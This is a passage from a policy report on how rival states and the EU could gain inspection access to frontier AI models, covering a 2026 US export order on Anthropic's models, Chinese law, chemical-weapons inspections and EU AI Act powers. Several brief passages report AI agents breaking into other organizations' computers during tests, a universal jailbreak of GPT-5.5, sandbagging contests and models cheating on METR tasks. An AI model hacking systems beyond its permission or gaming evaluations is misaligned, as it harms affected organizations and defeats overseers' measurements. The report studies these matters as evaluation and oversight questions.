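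This works only if China believes it. A negotiator may also overdo it, since a limit below 10 would leave nothing to agree on.

Putnam also distinguishes breaking an agreement by choice from "involuntary defection", when a state breaks one because it cannot get the necessary consent at home. One example would be a promise by Bessent that a developer refused to honor.

A private developer may refuse even a deal that benefits its country. In the invented example earlier in this report, equal black-box access gave the leading state information worth 2 and caused it a loss of 1. If the government receives all of the information and the developer bears all of the loss, the developer loses 1 and refuses. It would also refuse every other swap in that example, because it gains nothing from any of them.

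The government could solve this by paying the developer between 1 and 2. If China gave grey-box access in return for black-box access, the information would be worth 4 to the government, which could then pay up to that amount. Equal grey-box access would cost the developer 5 and bring the government only 4, so China would have to provide some of the money. In reality, the government would bear part of the loss because a stronger rival threatens its security, so the developer would need less compensation.

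### Requests and refusals in 2026

Anthropic chose to exclude Chinese companies before any order required it. In September 2025 it extended its existing restrictions to all majority Chinese-owned companies, including their overseas operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025).

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws by itself, and gave it to about 50 organizations so they could repair their own systems. That month, at a conference in Singapore, an employee of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic's representatives for access. Anthropic declined, according to *China seeking access to Anthropic’s Mythos model*, Keegan's summary of a New York Times report. The request alarmed White House officials, who suspected it was an attempt to get the model for the Chinese government.

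The published account doesn't establish whether Beijing was behind the request or how deeply the think tank wanted to examine the model. But the request may be the closest thing on the public record to China asking for access to a restricted American model, and a company turned it down.

The American government also had to ask Anthropic for wider access to Mythos. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went to the White House on April 17, when the administration was seeking that access.

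Later in April the White House objected to Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 organizations to about 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* attributes the objection to the risk of misuse and a worry that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many users without slowing the government's own work. Anthropic replied that computing power was "not a constraint" and that it was still discussing new partners with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). At this stage officials had stated a preference but had published no order to back it.

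#### The June order

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a license before exporting either model or providing it to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

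The order did not cover American users. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Accounts differ on why the White House shut down Anthropic's model Fable. Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. White House adviser David Sacks wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Nolan, 2026). A person familiar with the company told Nolan that it had 90 minutes to comply and no earlier warning of a security threat. Anthropic considered the finding minor and later reported that every model it tested, including weaker ones and China's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration.

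There may have been another reason for the order. *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic’s Mythos Controversy* cites people familiar with the matter who said it followed a dispute over Anthropic's decision to give Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that American officials alleged had ties to China. If a suspected link to China was enough to cause trouble for a company in an allied country, a Chinese inspection team would need very strong political backing in Washington.

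| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | The public | A small number of trusted partners |
| June 12 | Nobody outside Anthropic | Nobody outside Anthropic |
| June 26 | Nobody outside Anthropic | Selected American organizations |
| July 1 | The public, worldwide | Selected American organizations, with talks under way about adding others |

Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also promised the government, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to help with the tests, and computing power for research. It described these promises as partly a continuation of existing work, but the government still ended the dispute with a promise of more access than it had before.

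The settlement is conditional. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that Commerce reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Lutnick's letter set no criteria for doing so and offered Anthropic no hearing or appeal.

### Two vetoes over one model

A foreign tester who wants to examine a closed American model therefore needs permission from both the developer and the US government. Anthropic could turn away the Chinese think tank without consulting the government, and the government could cut off foreigners Anthropic had already accepted. The European Union, for example, lost its newly negotiated access to Mythos within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

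Blocking access is much easier than granting it. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the June order and did not need to. One department could therefore interrupt an inspection program that several others had spent months negotiating. An access agreement would need a written exemption from such orders, or at least a rule about who may suspend it and for how long.

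The government's legal power may also depend on the level of access. Under American export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt is probably not such a release, because the user never sees the model's weights or source code. Mayer Brown adds that the Commerce Department treated remote use of cloud software as outside the controls in three opinions between 2009 and 2014. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors doubted the department already had it.

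Commerce could answer that distillation makes black-box access nearly equivalent to a release. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the order on June 23, but the department lifted the controls a week later. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, access to weights is much more likely to count as a release. So the government's veto seems strongest for white-box access and weakest for the black-box access that a first agreement would probably involve. A developer can turn away a black-box tester without an export law by declining to open an account.

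Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Chinese officials have asked why Anthropic denies China access to its systems for normal purposes. In late August, a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster wrote that "substantive" talks could begin only after the United States proved that its AI companies are subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. The post was partly propaganda, but the demand is reasonable in Putnam's terms, because China wants evidence that Washington can deliver what it promises.

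The June order may also have weakened an American bargaining position. A negotiator who says Anthropic will never agree to 30 days of testing now has to explain why the US government could get Fable switched off in an evening. Blocking access is easier than compelling it, but China may not accept that explanation.

### Could Chinese developers refuse?

Chinese law gives a developer little room to refuse the state. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to support and cooperate with intelligence work. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to cooperate when security agencies collect data for national security or criminal investigations. It also forbids them to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. Neither law mentions inspections of AI models by a foreign state, but a Chinese developer would be unwise to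 admit foreign inspectors without Beijing's permission or to refuse them after Beijing had agreed to admit them.

Chinese regulators penalized the ride-hailing company Didi after it listed its shares in New York in June 2021 despite their concerns about its data. Within days, the internet regulator ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. The company later left the New York exchange and paid a fine of about $1.2 billion.

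A dispute over company audits is a closer parallel to an access agreement. For more than a decade, China did not let an American regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, fully inspect the auditors of Chinese companies listed in the United States. The companies had strong commercial reasons to cooperate, but Beijing treated the auditors' papers as a matter of sovereignty. In 2020 Congress passed a law that could have removed the companies from American exchanges. Beijing agreed to inspections in August 2022, and American inspectors examined audit papers in Hong Kong that autumn.

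China has opened private audit records to American inspectors under commercial pressure, and the government's consent was decisive. But audit papers are much less valuable to a rival than a frontier model, and Congress has no equally strong threat against AI developers that don't depend on American stock exchanges.

Many Chinese developers already publish the weights of their released models, so they would have little reason to resist tests of those models. Openness brings them users, and Thorbecke (2026), in *Anthropic’s retreat is a win for Chinese open-source AI*, argued that the June shutdown let them claim to be more reliable as well as cheaper. Some of their staff also believe in openness on principle. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, quotes the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu, who wrote that the most advanced AI should be open and cheap for everyone and did not trust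 Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it.

For unreleased models, however, Chinese developers would have the same commercial objections as American companies, and the Chinese government might well share them. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that some Chinese experts fear joint evaluations could become a way to spy on Chinese AI companies, and that Beijing would probably consider white-box inspection unacceptable. A developer could therefore block foreign access by lobbying officials, without publicly refusing it.

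An American negotiator can therefore say that a company refuses access. A Chinese negotiator would sound implausible saying that, but could point to the security ministries instead. According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese observers also worry that Congress or a new administration could later undo an agreement, then use China's concessions as evidence that it was not complying.

In both countries, a developer that has formally agreed to foreign access can still withhold help, such as the kind of advice Z.ai gave CAISI on prompting GLM-5.2.

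### Private plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, is the best precedent for sending foreign inspectors into private companies. Some chemicals with ordinary uses can also be used to make weapons. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient of some inks and can be turned into mustard gas. The treaty therefore lets inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body, visit commercial plants as well as military sites.

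The chemical industry took part in the negotiations for years. The main American trade group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, advised US negotiators through the 1980s. In 1989 a conference in Canberra brought together officials and company representatives from more than 60 countries. Governments also ran trial inspections at working plants and reported the results to the negotiators in Geneva. These trials let companies learn what inspectors would need to see and which secrets they could protect before anyone had to accept a binding rule.

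American companies also stood to lose exports if the United States stayed out of the treaty, which restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined. The association warned that the losses could reach $600 million a year, and it lobbied the Senate in favor of the treaty.

Several rules protect trade secrets. OPCW inspectors sign secrecy agreements that continue for five years after they leave the organization. A country can object in advance to particular inspectors. The 1998 American law that implements the treaty goes further. It lets companies sue the US government for damages if an inspection team reveals their secrets, and it prohibits sending samples collected in the United States abroad for analysis.

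Under the same law, if a company refuses a routine inspection, the government must get an administrative warrant, which requires less evidence than a criminal one. If the company refuses a challenge inspection, which another country requests because it suspects a violation, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. A company can therefore make the government go to court, but it has no final veto over a routine inspection. The president can refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, an exception that critics said other countries could copy.

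#### Where the comparison fails

An AI inspection would put more of a company's secrets at risk than a chemical inspection does. Chemical inspectors mainly need to know what a plant makes and in what quantity, so a company can often cover a control panel or remove a customer's name without hiding that information. AI inspectors would often want to measure the same ability that the company wants to keep from its rivals. An inspector who copied a model's weights would also have something as good as the original, which isn't possible with a chemical plant.

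The inspectors would also differ from the OPCW's, who come from many countries and answer to an organization that almost every state belongs to. In an agreement between two rivals, the inspectors would probably work for the other side and be beyond the reach of the host's courts.

Chemical companies also gave up very little business, because they were not selling chemical weapons. Thousands of plants around the world bore the cost of inspections, including those of each company's competitors. An AI agreement might affect only a few developers, and a company that gave foreigners access to its best model could lose ground to one that did not. American developers also have no obvious equivalent of the threatened chemical exports, since China has not approved their models for use there.

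Negotiations over biological weapons may be a better guide to how AI companies would react. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because inspections could expose companies' confidential information. The American drug industry had opposed several of the draft's inspection provisions. Drug companies, like AI developers, depend heavily on knowledge that is expensive to produce but easy to copy.

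The chemical industry supported the chemical weapons treaty, and the Senate approved it in April 1997, but routine inspections of commercial plants in the United States did not begin until 2000.

### Buying out or overriding a refusal

The US government could promise to compensate a developer for losses from anything a foreign inspector leaked, in an arrangement modeled on the American chemical weapons law. But the developer would have to prove that the inspection caused its loss. If a Chinese model improved six months later, Anthropic could hardly tell whether the cause was a leak by the inspectors or earlier distillation of its models. A fixed payment in advance would avoid this problem, though the developer would have a reason to overstate its likely loss.

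Governments can also use contracts to pressure developers, but they can't easily threaten to stop buying a product they badly need. In 2026 this pressure worked poorly. Anthropic, concerned about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, refused Pentagon terms that would have allowed use for "all lawful purposes". The Pentagon then labeled it a supply-chain risk, which threatened its government business, but Anthropic went to court instead of giving in. By late April, Axios reported, the White House was drafting guidance to help agencies get around the designation, partly so that they could use Mythos.

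That dispute concerned uses that Anthropic objected to on principle. The company's stated reason for excluding Chinese companies is American national security, so it might be more flexible if the American government asked for an exception. It has also called for global coordination on AI risks. A developer that cared mainly about its competitive position would probably want money in return for access.

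The June settlement suggests a third method. Commerce could let developers sell powerful models abroad only if they accept foreign inspectors. This might work, since developers want foreign customers, but the legal basis is doubtful. Nolan also quotes Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, who warned that the June order could make developers less open with the government about their models.

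Finally, Congress could require developers to admit inspectors, with a warrant procedure like the one for chemical plants. This would be the most reliable solution because no single company or department could reverse it. But it would also add Congress to those who could block an agreement. Companies could still claim compensation, since the Supreme Court ruled in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the Constitution's protection of property can cover trade secrets.

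Negotiators could also word the agreement so that fewer developers can block it. Any one developer could block an agreement that required access to every leading American model, but if it required access to at least one, the government could choose the most willing company and pay it. China would get less from this, because the most willing company might not have the most capable model.

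## The European Union's legal power to demand access

The European Union can pressure a reluctant developer because it controls who may sell in a market of about 450 million people. Its AI companies are behind the leading American and Chinese ones, so it has little model access to offer in exchange. Instead, the EU AI Act obliges developers that do business in the EU to admit European inspectors. The obligation applies wherever the developer is based, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

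### What the AI Office can demand

The main powers are in Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 of the Act. The European Commission exercises them mostly through its AI Office.

| Article | What the Commission may do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and other information | When it needs them to assess whether a developer is complying with the Act |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and request access to it | When the information from Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
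| 93 | Request changes, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | When "necessary and appropriate" |
| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | When a developer intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, including by refusing access |

A model has "systemic risk" if it is among the most capable and could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation by sending the AI Office an alert about such a model. The AI Office must consult a board of member states' representatives before it evaluates a model, and its request for access must state the reasons, the deadline and the possible fines.

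Article 92 describes access as use of the model through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but doesn't mention weights. In July 2026 the Commission clarified in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) that access can include weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. The Commission may also ask for everything the developer's own employees can use.

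The AI Office can therefore demand anything from black-box to white-box access, which is more than the US or Chinese government is known to get routinely from its own country's closed-model developers. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. An official could hardly justify demanding a chatbot's weights just to learn whether it refuses certain questions, but would have a much better case if the evaluation needed to establish whether a model could plan an attack on a power grid.

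The Commission can also require a developer to stop logging what the evaluators do. This prevents the developer from learning the test questions and preparing its next model for them. But logs are one of the main ways to detect that an inspector is distilling a model, so a state would be reckless to accept the same rule for a rival's inspectors.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. It must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with the developer, and whether they have had contracts with any developer during at least the previous 12 months. The experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain suitable security. A developer can object that an expert isn't independent or qualified, but the Commission decides.

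A separate amendment to the Act in July 2026 gave the AI Office some new enforcement powers, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, but it left these four articles unchanged.

### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered security and copyright, among other subjects. Nemko's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* reports that the Commission also asked what access developers give outside evaluators and how they follow up on the evaluators' recommendations. The answers should help the AI Office decide what access it can reasonably demand for itself.

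OpenAI and Anthropic received requests for information after their agents broke into other organizations' computers during tests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission asked for more in November, including the number of incidents and what the companies had changed since. If those answers are also insufficient, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the models.

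It doesn't seem to have done so yet. The same newsletter describes an open letter in which several civil society groups and researchers, along with two members of the European Parliament, urged EU leaders to move from information requests to evaluations and, if needed, to fines and removal from the market. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had already said on September 11 that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

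A shortage of testers may be one reason for the delay, since white-box access would be of limited use to an office without enough people able to use it. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, announced plans for more evaluation capacity, especially in cybersecurity, but only by 2027 (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*).

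The legal basis is also in dispute. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that this puts the two companies' tests outside the AI Office's authority. The Commission could cite its own earlier guidance in reply. *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) treats a systemic-risk model as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service, even if only for internal use. This might cover a model that already does routine work inside the company, but probably not one that is still being tested.

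### The code of practice and outside evaluators

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused, and the first list of signatories included no Chinese developer.

Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI generally have to let independent evaluators test a systemic-risk model before it goes on the market unless, for example, the model is no riskier than one already assessed or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The developer chooses these evaluators, whereas the Commission chooses those used under Article 92 of the AI Act.

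The code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying a level. It defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether that means best practice (what leading developers accept as the best current methods), the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues think their three access levels correspond to these standards, with AL1 (black-box access) as best practice, AL2 as the state of the art, and AL3 (white-box access) as the more innovative option.

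The Commission has not adopted this interpretation, under which the meaning of "appropriate" would depend on what the industry does. If most developers let evaluators fine-tune their models, grey-box access would become best practice, and a company would find it harder to defend offering only black-box access. But developers could also keep the standard low if they all offered little access.

Researchers have proposed ways to give European evaluators deeper access without leaking the weights. Tlaie and Farrell examined how to secure remote evaluation, and Casper and colleagues describe a form of de facto white-box access that would also work. In a European Commission *Call for participants*, the AI Office has sought advice on "embedded evaluations", which presumably means tests by outsiders working inside the developer.

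All of these arrangements depend on the developer controlling what leaves its computers. The Commission's power to switch off logs would have to exclude the logs used for this control, because without them the developer could not tell whether an evaluator was reconstructing the model from its outputs.

### The Mythos negotiations

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the AI Office couldn't yet enforce a request for access. EU institutions were not among the first users and went without the model for weeks while the Commission negotiated. OpenAI offered the Commission access to its own technology, which may have made it harder for Anthropic to keep refusing. On June 1, Anthropic offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

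Eleven days later, the American export order stopped Anthropic from serving foreign users. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the order cut off ENISA, while some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept access to a preview version. The US government lifted the order on June 30, but ENISA still had to wait for access.

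ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September 10, about three months after selected partners first received it, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports that a newer version, Mythos 5.1, existed by then, but ENISA could not use it. ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

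The AI Office's new powers may not explain why ENISA got access to Mythos. ENISA began its tests about five weeks after those powers took effect, and Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Virkkunen had warned earlier in the year that access would become mandatory in August where necessary. But Anthropic had made its offer two months before the powers took effect, and the American order accounts for part of the delay. ENISA is also a separate agency from the AI Office. It wanted Mythos mainly to find flaws in software, and it seems to have received black-box access by agreement, not through an evaluation under Article 92.

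UK AISI tests some American models before their release, though no law entitles it to access them. This suggests that good relations can achieve more than legal powers.

### When a developer would refuse

A developer that finds access too costly can break the law and pay the fine, or keep its model out of the EU. In an invented example, a developer earns a profit of €2 billion from a model in the EU and has a worldwide turnover of €50 billion. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €1.5 billion. If the developer refuses access and the Commission only imposes this fine, the developer keeps €0.5 billion. If it grants access, it keeps €2 billion minus the cost of access, such as losses from leaked secrets.

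| Cost of granting access | If the Commission would only fine a refusal | If the Commission would also ban the model |
|---|---|---|
| €1 billion | Grants access | Grants access |
| €1.8 billion | Refuses and pays the fine | Grants access |
| €3 billion | Refuses and pays the fine | Keeps the model out of the EU |

The threat of removal from the market therefore matters more than the fine once giving access would cost the developer more than €1.5 billion. The Commission can make this threat fairly quickly, since the implementing regulation lets it keep a model off the market as an urgent interim measure before it opens formal proceedings. But a ban would also deprive European companies of the model, so a developer might doubt that the Commission would ban one that many of them relied on.

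A developer can also withhold a single model from the EU. In 2024 Meta kept the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 from European users, blaming unpredictable regulation. The AI Office would most want to examine the best models, whose secrets are also worth the most to their developers. If a company kept such a model for internal use or for a few American partners, the EU would have much less to threaten it with.

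### When the home state forbids access

In the example, the developer considers only its own losses. The US government may also fear that a careless European expert will let the weights reach a rival, and it can forbid access that the developer would have granted. Its legal power to do this is probably strongest for weights, the deepest access the Commission can request. The Commission could punish the developer for obeying the US government, but it still would not get the weights.

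The same problem could arise with China. A Chinese developer that sells a systemic-risk model in Europe has to answer requests under Article 91. Such a request could be valuable even for an open-weight model, because the EU could ask for training records, which CAISI can't get by downloading the weights. But Chinese law restricts what companies may hand to foreign law enforcement, so the developer might need Beijing's permission first. Constantin reported that the first requests went to developers around the world, but Virkkunen did not say which ones.

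### Washington's response

A foreign developer must open its model to the EU to sell in Europe, but its home government gets no right to test European models in return. The Act also doesn't cover models that European governments use only for military purposes. For the United States, I (what it learns from the other side's models) is therefore zero and L (what it loses by opening its own) could be large, while the profits from selling in Europe go to American companies.

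American officials have been hostile to European digital rules in general. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. That August, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. These threats would make the Commission think carefully before it demanded an American model's weights, even though they weren't specifically about Article 92.

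The EU has also sought a global AI agreement but has so far failed to persuade Trump, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarized. After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen hoped working with Congress would offer another way forward. Congress could support European access or pass a law against it.

### Could China copy the method?

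China already compels companies that offer AI services to its public to explain their training data and help inspectors. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) gives Chinese readers a fairly detailed account of what each of the four articles in the European version allows. But Beijing can't demand access to American models by threatening to close its market, because it has not approved them for public use and Anthropic refuses Chinese customers anyway.

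Beijing could instead offer to open its market in return for inspections. It has used market access similarly before. In late 2014 it issued rules that would have made companies selling technology to Chinese banks hand over source code, but it suspended the rules in 2015 after the United States and others objected. Later that year, IBM let Chinese officials view some of its source code in a controlled room where they could not copy it.

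An AI developer might accept similar conditions for a black-box test if the Chinese market were large enough, but American hostility is much greater now than in 2015, and Washington could forbid the deal. Beijing might have more success with a company such as Microsoft, which already sells other products in China and could lose those sales. But Microsoft could not open OpenAI's or Anthropic's models to Chinese inspectors just to protect its own business.

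## Access before release and access after it

Negotiators have to agree on when inspectors get access to a model as well as how deep that access goes. Early access can harm the host more than deeper access. A tester who only sends questions to a model three months before its launch may learn more secrets than one who fine-tunes it a month after.

### What each date gives away

Once a model is on general sale, its developer gives up little by granting a rival black-box access, because the rival can already get it by opening an account. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 after their release without any involvement from DeepSeek, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

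A Chinese tester would find it harder to open an account with Anthropic, which excludes Chinese-owned companies. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic also began checking the identity of some users to reduce unwanted use in countries such as China. But the proxy services that many Chinese users rely on would probably work for a tester too. A cautious host can also withhold the official evaluator's extra privileges.

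Before release, the same black-box access reveals much more. The rival can run its own tests to see how far ahead the developer's next model is. It also learns roughly what the developer will launch and when, so its own companies can plan a competing product. If the host allows enough queries, they can also start distilling the model early.

Developers protect this kind of information even from friendly testers. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR (2026) considered it reasonable for developers to check such reports for secrets, but a developer would not get to check a foreign inspector's report to the inspector's own government.

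An early tester can also find flaws that the developer hasn't fixed. UK AISI found a "universal jailbreak" for GPT-5.5, a general way around its safeguards, after six hours of expert work, and OpenAI changed the safeguards before launch. A rival's testers might keep such a flaw to themselves. If the model were good at hacking, they could also use it to search for weaknesses in other people's software before the owners could use it for defense. Transformer reported that central banks and intelligence agencies outside the United States worried about a similar disadvantage when Anthropic limited its first Mythos model to American organizations and UK AISI.

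Secrecy before a launch is far from complete. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners, so a rival might hear something about a coming model even without being given access. But unlike those partners, a rival government has no business relationship to protect.

Some kinds of deep access matter more than early access. A preview loses most of its value on launch day, and a three-month preview can bring distillation forward by three months at most. A state eight months behind could use copied weights for about eight months before its own models caught up. Early black-box access therefore probably harms the leading state more than well-supervised grey-box access after release, but less than any access that results in the weights being copied.

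### What each date offers the evaluator

An evaluator who tests a model early may influence its release. UK AISI's work on GPT-5.5 led to a repair, but the institute could not test the final safeguards, so outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's claim that the repair worked. A government with power over the developer can have more influence. Before the limited launch of GPT-5.6 that Washington requested, OpenAI showed officials its plans and the models' capabilities, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the number of approved organizations at about 20.

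A Chinese inspector would have no such power over OpenAI unless an agreement provided it, and Washington is very unlikely to let Beijing delay an American product. An early test could still give Beijing a warning. If a model could plan an attack on a power grid, Chinese grid operators would have some weeks to improve their defenses before the public could use the model.

After release, an evaluator can only record harm that is already possible. Testing a closed model at that stage is still worthwhile, because the developer can repair or withdraw it. Nobody can recall published weights, so a test of an open-weight model does the most good before publication.

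One advantage of access after release is that the evaluator tests the product people actually use. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change significantly during the last 20 business days before its release.

### How much time evaluators get

Charnock and colleagues describe a range of access before release, from none, through less than a week, to more than 20 business days. The EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as the appropriate minimum for most evaluations, but evaluators often get much less. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the periods that companies and evaluators have disclosed, including most of those below.

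| Model | Release | Outside evaluator | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of testing, starting 4 weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Under a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
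| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | A one-week window |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | UK AISI | None |

Many companies don't disclose how long testers had access, so these cases may not be typical. But they include some of the most experienced testers, working with developers that wanted their help. Apollo Research, which specializes in deceptive behavior by models, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it would have needed much more time to develop the experiments.

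The last row concerns an ally. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI, although similar American organizations had access. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. The exclusion didn't last. The system card for the next version, which *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed in November, again has a section on UK AISI's testing.

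With one to three weeks, evaluators can usually find only obvious weaknesses, using tests they already have. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators need longer to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. An evaluator who suspects cheating needs even more time. In the sandbagging contest run by Taylor and colleagues, 160 person-hours proved too few, which is a full working week for a team of four.

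Each extra week of access before release gives the rival another week of advance knowledge, while an extra week after release mainly takes up the host's staff time. Two states could therefore agree on a short test before release for the most urgent dangers and a much longer one afterwards.

### What a few months are worth

METR measures AI progress with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that a model completes half the time. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the horizon's doubling time at about 3.6 months. If the trend is steady, a model that comes *t* months after another has a horizon 2^(*t*/3.6) times as long.

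| Difference in time | Ratio of time horizons |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.05 |
| 20 business days | 1.2 |
| 3 months | 1.8 |
| 8 months | 4.7 |
| 11 months | 8.3 |

A three-month preview would show a rival a model with a horizon about 1.8 times as long as that of the best model on sale. If the rival's own best model is eight months behind the public frontier, as CAISI estimated for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the frontier model's horizon is about 4.7 times as long as the rival's. The previewed model would be 11 months ahead of the rival's, with a horizon about 8.3 times as long.

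The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A 10% change in either direction would give a three-month ratio of 1.7 to 1.9 and an eight-month ratio of 4.1 to 5.5.

The time horizons of individual models are much less certain. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR estimated about 11 hours if it counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider either number a robust measurement. A negotiator could therefore reach very different conclusions about how far ahead a model is, depending on how cheating is counted.

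Equal ratios between time horizons don't always mean equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. For AI, tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard as tasks that take 30 minutes, so raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Task length also measures only one kind of ability. The research institute Epoch AI found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and cautioned that it might not extend to other work. METR has also tried to test judgment, by having models design evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful, though newer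 models came closer to an acceptable standard than those of a year earlier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from METR's data with figures for real work inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolations were 33 and 41 times too long.

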